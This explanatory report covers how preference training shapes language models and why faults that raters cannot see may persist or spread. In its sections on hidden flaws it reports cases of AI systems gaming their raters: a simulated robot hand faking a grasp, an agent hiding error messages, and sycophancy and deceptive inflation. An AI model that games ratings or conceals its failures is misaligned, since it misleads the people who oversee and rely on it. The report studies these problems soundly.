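# Preference training and the traits raters cannot see

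## How preference training works and what is claimed about it

Preference training is a stage in building AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers show a judge two or more answers to the same request, record which one the judge prefers, and adjust the model to write more answers like it. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Preference training suits goals that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact, because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one.

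The result of preference training depends on what the judge notices. Someone who compares two answers for a minute will notice an insult but may well miss an invented statistic. This leads to the suspicion that preference training removes the faults people can see and leaves the others in place, or makes them worse. Testing this requires knowing where in training a judge can miss a fault, and what evidence would show that a fault is gone and not just hidden.

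### From base model to assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office.

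Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually precedes preference training. Developers train the model on example answers, which it learns to imitate piece by piece. In Lambert's account, SFT teaches the question-and-answer format, while preference training shapes style and the subtler qualities that people like but cannot easily quantify. Unlike an example to copy, a comparison also includes an answer to avoid.

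*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic sequence. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made the language model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored high. This stage used no new human labels, so the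 contractors' judgement influenced it only through the reward model.

Preference training succeeds at producing outputs that raters prefer. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

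### How a choice becomes a score

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B when their scores are r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to summarise a lease. Answer A is courteous but misstates the three-month notice period as one month. Answer B is curt but correct. A reward model that scores A at 2 and B at 1 predicts that a rater will choose A with probability e²/(e² + e), about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

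The rater has two minutes, does not open the lease, and picks A. Training then raises A's score and lowers B's. The lower the probability the reward model gave her choice, the larger the change. Her vote doesn't record her reason, so it counts in favour of the wrong notice period, which she never noticed, as much as the courtesy she liked. Over thousands of comparisons such accidents cancel out, provided that wrong details turn up as often in losing answers as in winning ones. They do not cancel if the errors tend to accompany something raters like, or if the errors themselves make an answer look better.

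Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person responds at random. This works for slips of attention, but errors that most raters make in the same direction are not random, so the formula treats them as preferences.

### The limit on drift, and a shortcut

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, generally the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form. The training maximises

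average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have shifted, and β sets the price of the shift. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the SFT model was equally likely to write A and B about the lease, and A scores one point higher. A β of 1 then makes A about 2.7 times as likely as B, and a β of 0.1 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Lowering β raises the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. With enough pressure, the model almost never writes B, even if only 73% of raters prefer A. Real training runs only approximate the exact solution, but they push the model in the same direction.

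Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to do without a separate reward model. Solved for the reward, the equation gives β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the common term cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(new(A)/old(A)) − β log(new(B)/old(B)))

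Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference into a probability. The probabilities on the right all come from the language models themselves. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model until the formula fits the recorded choices. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat reinforcement learning with less computation.

Like the longer route, DPO learns from which answer the rater chose, so it is just as easily affected by what the rater overlooks. It may matter that DPO normally trains on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning scores new ones that the model writes during training, including kinds no rater has compared. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, uses reinforcement learning so that the score acts on the model's current output.

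### Who the raters are

A rater is whoever supplies the judgement, and raters differ in what they can see. Traditionally, they are paid annotators. Christiano and colleagues had annotators compare video clips one to two seconds long, and the average pair took them three to five seconds. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors read text. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, and the contractors could not see the setting in which a prompt or answer would appear. Companies still employ such people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

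Users can also be raters. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one of their reward models on such votes. Users know what they wanted, while annotators have to guess. But users often ask because they don't know the answer, which can make it hard for them to judge whether a response is correct.

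The third kind of rater is another AI model that applies criteria written by people. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open recipe, follows preference tuning with reinforcement learning, using rewards from both AI judges and automatic checks, for example in mathematics. *Rufus-Air* used no new human labels and took its scores from an existing open reward model. The new model could inherit anything that the raters behind that reward model had missed.

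### Three standards for a good answer

The lease summary example involves three verdicts, which can differ. The rater chose A, but her considered judgement, the one she would reach with the lease in hand and enough time to read it, would be B. The third verdict is the reward model's score, which imitates ratings like hers and is the only one of the three that the language model is trained to raise.

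Wen and colleagues express the same distinction as three reward functions. They use correctness to represent what developers truly want, and experts without a time limit usually establish what is correct. In one of their tasks, a panel of three to five people had taken as long as they needed to settle the right answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). The raters in the experiment had three minutes per answer. A considered judgement is harder to get for tone or political slant, where there is no answer key and careful people may still disagree.

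The reward models in Ouyang and colleagues' study predicted contractors' choices with about 72% accuracy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on ordinary answers a reward model did roughly as well as a fellow contractor would. A reward model can still have weaknesses that heavy optimization exploits. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that raised its automatic score by writing barely readable text, which any reader could have rejected. A mismatch between the rating and the considered judgement is harder to fix, because hiring more raters of the same kind will not expose it and a more accurate reward model will reproduce it more closely.

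### The claim, and four fates of a trait

When raters would object to a trait, such as stating falsehoods, they may still detect some instances of it and miss others. The visible form of the trait is the one raters detect in the time and with the information they have, and the hidden form is the one they mostly miss. The claim is that preference training lowers the rate of the visible form but not of the hidden form. A stronger version holds that the hidden form becomes more common.

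Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They made the already familiar argument that a language model can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate highly, because the reward model learns from human approval. They were more careful about particular traits, writing that RLHF could amplify sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy) but that the extent to which RLHF causes it remained unclear.

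Training may, however, generalise, so that a model that learns to avoid the falsehoods raters catch comes to avoid falsehoods in general. Ouyang and colleagues gave examples of instruction-following carrying over to computer code and to languages other than English, though both were rare in the training data. They did not measure the effect, and following instructions is different from being honest, but the examples show that the effects of training can extend beyond the cases raters have judged.

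A trait can therefore meet one of four fates. Telling them apart takes two measurements, each made before and after preference training.

| Fate of the trait | What the original raters find after training | What a better-informed check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Fewer instances | Fewer instances, including those the raters miss |
| Suppressed only where raters look | Fewer instances | No fall in the instances the raters miss |
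| Left alone | Little change | Little change |
| Increased | Fewer, more or no change | More instances than before |

Checks by people better informed than the raters are essential, and early results often lack them. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. This is a large improvement, but the figures come from contractors' own labels. InstructGPT could have made up less, or its inventions could have become harder to spot. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. The model had therefore not merely learned the tastes of 40 people, but nothing suggests that the second group could detect more inventions than the first.

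Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot mixes the effect of preference training with the effects of SFT and, in recent models, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the same model) from just before and just after the preference stage better isolates the effect of preference training.

### A hand that seemed to grasp

The best-known example of a hidden fault is a simulated robot described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues. The robot was supposed to pick up objects, and human evaluators compared pairs of video clips and chose the better one. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Training produced this false appearance because the evaluators rewarded it, which makes it an increase in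 the terms above. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge, and OpenAI reports that this fixed the problem. This is a single anecdote without figures, and the information missing from the clips, depth, was simple.

The example does show that whether a trait is hidden depends on who is judging and what they have to work with. People looking at a flat picture could not see that the grasp was false, but people who had the lines could. A finding about annotators with three minutes may therefore not hold for users, specialists with a day, or an AI judge.

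Christiano and colleagues met the same limit in simulated robot tasks and dealt with it differently. The standard versions of these tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Nobody can see torque in a short clip, so the researchers dropped the penalty. They also told contractors to judge only what they saw. That was reasonable for an experiment on learning from what people see, but it meant that the ratings did not directly reward the robot for moving gently.

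Casper and colleagues describe the hand example as a case of partial observability, in which raters lack some of the information. They consider this problem tractable because developers can show raters more. The rater of the lease summary, for instance, needs only the lease and some time. But Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental limit of RLHF that people judge some difficult work badly even with full information and ample time.

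## What theory predicts for visible and hidden traits

Errors that raters overlook, like the wrong notice period in the lease summary, can still become more or less common in training, because training changes how often the model gives the answers that contain them. If we know the starting model's answers and their rewards, the exact solution from the last section gives the rate of any trait after training. It is harder to work out what reward a trait gets when raters mostly miss it.

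### How the rate of a trait changes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with that exact solution. Let k stand for 1/β, so that a larger k means more optimization pressure. (The paper itself uses β for the pressure, the reverse of the usage above.) For a given prompt,

new(y) = old(y) × exp(k·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(k·r) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

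Let g(y) be 1 if answer y has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let E stand for an average over the starting model's answers. The old rate of the trait is E[g], and the new rate is E[g·exp(k·r)]/Z. Since Z is E[exp(k·r)], subtracting one rate from the other gives

change in rate = (E[g·exp(k·r)] − E[g]·E[exp(k·r)]) / Z = Cov(g, exp(k·r)) / Z

The numerator is a covariance by definition, so this step is exact. A trait spreads when the answers that have it score better, on this exponential scale, than the answers that lack it, even if nobody likes or notices the trait.

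The same result can be written as p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z, where p is the old rate, m₁ is the average of exp(k·r) among answers with the trait, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait. For example, if the starting model gives the right answer whatever the user believes, training has few sycophantic answers to promote.

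Under light pressure, exp(k·r) is roughly 1 + k·r, so the change is roughly k × Cov(g, r). Its direction then depends only on whether answers with the trait have a higher or lower average reward than answers without it. Under heavy pressure, the change can go in the opposite direction from the one the average rewards predict, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so light pressure increases it. At k = 1, however, the average of exp(k·r) is 2.7 for agreement and 15.7 for correction, so training reduces agreement.

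A similar identity holds for best-of-N selection, in which a developer draws N answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The change in the trait's rate is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Drawing more answers has much the same effect as raising k.

### An invented example with two flaws

Suppose a model gives clean answers 60% of the time, blatantly flawed answers 20% of the time and subtly flawed answers 20% of the time. Raters give blatantly flawed answers a reward of −3. They cannot tell subtly flawed answers from clean ones, so both earn 0. At a pressure of 1, training multiplies the blatantly flawed share by e⁻³, or about 0.05, and leaves the other two shares unchanged. The three values then add up to 0.81, and dividing each by that total gives 74.1% clean, 1.2% blatantly flawed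 and 24.7% subtly flawed answers.

The subtle flaw has become more common, although the raters are indifferent to it, because it has taken over part of the share that the blatant flaw lost, in proportion to its own starting share. This kind of growth cannot take it above 25% of answers, or one subtly flawed answer for every three clean ones, however strong the pressure.

The outcome changes a great deal if the subtle flaw earns even a small reward or penalty of its own:

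| Reward for the subtle flaw | Clean | Blatant | Subtle | Subtle at pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 74.1% | 1.2% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| +0.5 | 63.9% | 1.1% | 35.1% | 80.2% |
| −1 | 87.8% | 1.5% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

In the row with a reward of 0, the original raters would see flaws fall from 20% of answers to about 1%. A better-informed check would show that the total share of flawed answers had fallen from 40% to 26%, and that about 95% of the remaining flawed answers had the flaw that raters miss, up from half. Training would have improved the model, but mainly by removing the flaws that raters could see.

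The subtle flaw can become rarer even with a smaller penalty than the blatant one. At a pressure of 1, any penalty above about 0.27 is enough, and the threshold falls as pressure rises. Whether the subtle flaw becomes more or less common therefore depends on fairly small differences in reward, which come from raters' choices.

### From choices to a reward gap

The relevant comparisons for sycophancy pair an answer that agrees with the user's mistake with one that corrects it. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P/(1 − P)). Shapira and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices exactly, the mean reward gap between the two answers equals the average of these log-odds over all such pairs. When the fit is imperfect, the link holds only if the bias in the choices is large compared with the error of the fit.

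Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative because the rare heavy losses outweigh the frequent narrow wins. Under light pressure, training would reduce agreement overall while still favouring mild agreement over correction, which a single figure for "sycophancy" would not show.

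Raters might favour agreement because it feels kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if raters share the misconception, the bias should be strongest among people who rate answers to their own prompts.

To find out how common such gaps are, they used factual questions to which a user had added a guess ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score. The figure was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

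Correction earned a higher reward on most prompts, so the theory predicts that light pressure would make a model less sycophantic on those prompts. The share of prompts with a positive gap does not settle the overall direction, which also depends on the size of the gaps and on how often the starting model agrees. Part of the gap may also reflect higher rewards for encouraging prose, because the two sets of instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth.

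To test whether the sign of the gap predicts how behaviour changes, they then sorted the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one, as predicted. They used the same reward model to measure the gaps and select the answers, so the result mainly shows that a gap found in one model's answers carries over to another's. It reveals little about the people whose choices trained the reward model. The theory also gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but the researchers did not try it in training.

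### Differences that are close and differences that are hidden

Raters do not usually check everything, and Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models what this does to their choices:

log-odds of choosing A over B = d + a × gap

The gap is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering the answers fully. Attention, a, measures how much of that difference affects the choice. (Xing calls it β, but this report uses β in two other ways.) The default, d, is a bias unrelated to the gap, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first or has the more familiar format. The equation's form is based on an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. Xing presents it as a simplification motivated by that theory, not a strict consequence of it.

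With no default, raters choose the better answer 88% of the time when a gap of 2 is seen at full attention (a = 1). At an attention of 0.1, the log-odds fall to 0.2 and raters choose the better answer 55% of the time, the same rate as for a true gap of 0.2 seen at full attention. Xing calls the small gap "hard because close" and the large, poorly seen one "hard because hidden". A standard reward model treats the two cases alike, so it penalizes a serious fault that raters seldom notice as lightly as a trivial one.

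Inattention on its own weakens the correction of a hidden flaw. For training to favour the flaw over clean answers, the flaw has to come with something that raters like. Suppose the subtle flaw in the invented example is as bad as the blatant one, a gap of 3, but raters give it an attention of 0.1. Its reward is then −0.3, and its share falls from 20% to 19.5% at a pressure of 1 and to 6.9% at a pressure of 5. If there is also a default of 0.5 in favour of the subtly flawed answers, perhaps because they sound more certain, the reward becomes +0.2. The share then rises to 28.6% at a pressure of 1 and 47.5% at a pressure of 5.

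Such a default can be hard to detect. If raters lean towards familiar formats by the same amount in every comparison, the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices perfectly, and the reward model learns the lean as if it were quality. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to separate value, attention and default, because for any set of true values, some set of defaults reproduces the same choices, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

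Uneven attention causes a different problem, which Xing illustrates with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right in each comparison. This pattern could happen if C's fault is obvious next to B but hard to see next to A. The Bradley–Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, so A's lead over C should equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Here A's lead over C is 0.4, but the other two leads add up to 2.4. With C set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority of raters correctly preferred A to B.

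Low attention also makes labels less informative. When the product of attention (a) and the gap is small, the number of labels needed to tell which of two answers is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(a² × gap²). For a gap of 2 and an error rate of at most 5%, Xing's bound gives a minimum of 2 labels at full attention and 82 at an attention of 0.1. The contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT usually supplied one label per comparison. But a reward model pools evidence from many prompts, which helps if the hidden flaw looks similar across them.

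Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models, leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. If every model had a single underlying score, the log-odds would add up as in the example, apart from sampling noise. The part that did not add up was 4.2% of the total variation. In simulations with noise alone, it averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is real but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing notes that the votes pool many people and prompts, which could produce the same pattern without any lack of attention. The test is therefore stronger evidence against single-score models of preference than it is for uneven attention.

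In a second dataset, attention varied between people. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the same true difference on their choices varied sixfold between them. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times carried some. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Xing suggests that annotation platforms should record response times. These may be less useful for hidden flaws than for angles, because a rater who doesn't suspect that a statistic is invented has no reason to slow down.

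### Judging from part of the record

Paying more attention does not help a rater who lacks the relevant information, like the people watching the robot hand on a flat screen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case of a rater who sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the result by its expected value under that belief. Standard preference training then rewards the system for how good its work looks to the rater.

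Let J be the average true value of a system's behaviour and J_obs its average apparent value. The rater overestimates some outcomes and underestimates others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose one system has the best apparent value, another has the best true value, and neither is best by both standards. The first has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second, so its J_obs − J is larger. This is possible only if its overestimation (E⁺) is higher, its underestimation (E⁻) is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation that comes with higher apparent value deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation that comes with lower true value overjustification. They prove that the system with the best apparent value must show at least one of the two. Deception in this sense doesn't require the system to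 intend it.

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software while the rater reads a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a log that doesn't mention the software could mean that the agent never tried to install it or that it failed and hid the failure. What the agent learns depends on how suspicious the rater is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater gives −1 to an openly reported failure, −4 to a concealed failure and 0 to no attempt. A log that doesn't mention the software then scores −4 times the probability that the rater assigns to concealment. When an installation fails, hiding the error scores better than reporting it only if that probability is below 25%, so a more suspicious rater can remove the incentive to hide errors without seeing any more of what the agent did.

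Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log, and a distrustful rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. This is overjustification, and in a chatbot it might look like an answer padded with evidence of its thoroughness.

The theorem rests on strong conditions. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. The rater must choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to expected values. Comparisons must be unlimited, and training must reach the highest possible apparent value. The result extends to DPO because DPO fits the same choices. In simulations of the two installation examples, the point at which the agent changed its behaviour matched the theory, with four exceptions in the second example. The simulations used very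 small problems and an artificial rater, so they mostly confirm the algebra.

The theorem compares the trained system with an ideal one, not with the model before preference training. This is its most important limit for before-and-after comparisons, because a base model that often conceals failures could conceal fewer after training and still show deceptive inflation relative to the ideal. The theorem identifies an incentive that remains when training is complete, but it doesn't establish that training made hidden faults more common.

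Lang and colleagues also tested a correction that assumes developers know exactly how the rater forms beliefs. In three of four simulated cases, the correction led to the best behaviour where standard training had not, although they attributed one of the three to luck. The fourth case failed because a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the rater's choices could not reveal how they would value the two outcomes. In practice, developers do not know raters' beliefs in nearly this much detail.

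### Forecasts compared with real training

The covariance formula describes an idealised process. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it on actual training runs. The researchers altered a reward model to give more or less credit for headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model against each altered version, in 54 runs from six starting points. Before any run, they forecast the change in each feature from its covariance with the change in reward, using only answers from the current model.

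In 20 cases the forecast pointed the same way from all six starting points, and in all 20 the feature moved in that direction. The covariance explained 82% of the variation in the changes after 200 training steps. These figures exclude two of the eight altered reward models, which led to runaway length. The researchers had set the exclusion rule in advance.

A rival forecast based only on the changes in credit for the listed features explained 50%. It did worse mainly because it missed length, which nobody had set out to reward. The altered reward models could still favour longer answers because length and formatting tend to occur together. A trait that raters miss could likewise become more or less common if it is associated with traits that affect the score.

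These features are all visible, so the experiment's measure of undeserved reward is more relevant here. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) defines "rent" as the score from the reward model used in training minus the average score from two stronger reward models. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance ranked the alterations by their effect on rent almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200 the ranking had reversed, although it held for three realistic upgrades of the reward model. Wang and colleagues link the reversal to how far the model had moved from its starting point. A covariance measured at the start describes the answers a model gives then, and those answers change during training. Rent also leaves out any flaw that the stronger reward models missed too.

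The features in the runs also levelled off at about half the change that the exact solution implies for the chosen β. The percentages in the invented example are therefore a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size.

### When flaws occur together

The invented example assumed that no answer had both flaws. Suppose instead that each flaw still appears in 20% of answers, but half of the subtly flawed answers are also blatantly flawed. Raters again give −3 to any answer with the blatant flaw and never notice the subtle one. At a pressure of 1, the subtle flaw now falls from 20% to 13% of answers, because half of the answers that raters mark down also contain it. If the two flaws occur independently, the subtle flaw stays at 20%.

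| How the two flaws occur | Subtle flaw before | Subtle flaw after |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the same answer | 20% | 24.7% |
| Independently | 20% | 20.0% |
| Half of subtly flawed answers also have the blatant flaw | 20% | 13.0% |

How preference training affects a flaw that raters cannot see depends on how that flaw is related to the ones they can see. If carelessness causes both obvious and hidden errors, penalizing the obvious ones should reduce the hidden ones too. If the flaws are alternatives, as when a model can please a user either by flattering them or by leaving out an objection, penalizing the flattery makes the omission more likely.

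In a neural network, visible and hidden traits are also connected through shared parameters. The exact solution lets the probability of each answer change freely, but in a real model, making one answer less likely affects others. The reward model generalises too. After training on many blatant inventions, it may give a low score to a subtle one that every rater would have passed, which would put the subtle flaw in the −1 row of the earlier table. Or it may learn only the surface marks of blatant inventions and not penalise inventions that lack them. The formulas apply in either case, but they need the reward and the overlap between flaws as inputs, and both have to come from experiments.

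## What raters notice, what they miss and how tone sways them

The formulas in the last section depend on how much a fault lowers raters' judgement of an answer. Raters may penalise a fault too little because they don't notice it, because they notice it but don't care, or because they judge by something easier to see, such as a confident tone. Each problem calls for a different remedy. More time, for example, helps a rater who missed an error but not one who saw it and thought it trivial. All three problems can lead to the same recorded choice, so preference labels alone are not enough to tell them apart.

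| Failure | What happens with the lease summary | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The rater never sees that the notice period is wrong | Asking the rater to list errors, then comparing the list with a careful check |
| Noticing but not caring | The rater sees the wrong period but still prefers the courteous answer | Getting both the list of errors and the choice from the same person |
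| Being swayed by a substitute cue | The rater takes an assured tone as a sign of accuracy | Changing the tone while keeping the facts, then seeing whether the rater finds fewer errors |

If a fully informed rater still does not mind a fault, that fault is not a hidden trait, though developers or the public may object to it.

### Swapped choices

In choice-blindness experiments, psychologists secretly replace a person's choice with the option the person rejected and see whether the person objects. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this method to preference rating. Wu recruited 50 paid participants through the website Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from a public preference dataset. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a written reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the participant's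 choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

One participant had chosen an explanation of how Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". But only 21% of the written reasons drew on the swapped answer like this. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it"). Some participants who had not objected to any swap at the time described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so the 91% includes people who sensed that something was wrong.

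The experiment suggests that a short written reason is weak evidence of what a rater noticed. It does not measure how well people compare two answers side by side. Because the swaps came after the choices, they would not have changed the labels. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much more often than chance.

Wu then tested fifteen AI models as judges, on 200 pairs each. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly credited it with choosing the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could reread their explanations. When Wu left only the choice in the conversation, four models accepted the swap significantly more often, while six still caught nearly every swap. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

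Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told each model which answer it had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. AI judges in preference training do not normally receive such messages, so the result is better evidence of how easily a verdict can be overturned than of how good the verdict was.

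### When wrong labels cancel out and when they do not

Random labeling errors need not bias a model. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the correct lease summary, but a software bug reverses one label in five at random. The correct summary's recorded share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. Most labels still favor it, but its reward advantage under the Bradley–Terry formula drops from 2.2 to about 1.0. Random errors thus weaken the training against a fault without rewarding the fault.

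Wu measured this weakening by training reward models on 160,800 comparisons and reversing a growing share of the labels. In a model with 86 million parameters, the average score advantage of preferred answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it halved at about 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on test pairs with unaltered labels fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of training labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily overlook the damage.

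The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model's choice changed on 40% of test pairs if the reversed labels were on the closest comparisons, but on 23% if they were on the clearest ones. Raters are probably least sure about close comparisons.

Reversing half of the labels at random removes any information about the raters' preferences. When a reward model trained on such labels picked its highest-scoring answer out of 64, the result was no better than a random pick, although the top score kept rising as the number of answers grew. The model's scores still correlated with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A reward model can therefore favour long answers even when its labels contain no preference for length, so its length bias does not prove that the raters had one.

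Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in two datasets that use a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers. When the same person scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. When requests were paraphrases of each other, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a paraphrase of it at 0.

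Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion to report, as with the greeting, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange different scores. In 25, they judged that the person had no real preference, and in 14, that the person had formed one on the spot. Inattention could produce similar numbers, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content.

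In PluriHarms, raters who were more consistent than the median rated requests as 13 points more harmful, on average, than the rest did. Part of this link may be arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. That is a large change for safety data, but the ratings don't establish which verdict was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

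### Instructions, pay and strain

What raters detect also depends on how they work. For InstructGPT, usually only one contractor judged each comparison. For a newer open dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each comparison independently and justified their choice in one or two sentences. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part through the companies Scale AI and Translated. The instructions encouraged them to search the internet, which should help them catch some invented facts they would otherwise miss.

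Instructions also affect what raters notice. Annotators who compared code for this dataset had to consider whether it contained enough comments and followed established styles. That makes missing comments easier to notice, but it may leave less time for finding bugs.

Pay and strain are harder to assess. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite reports of low take-home pay, insecure contracts and high volumes in data work, along with evidence of psychological strain, most of it from content moderation and safety labelling. They note that there is little direct evidence about preference rating, and that public datasets usually lack records of workload, breaks or what a rater had seen earlier.

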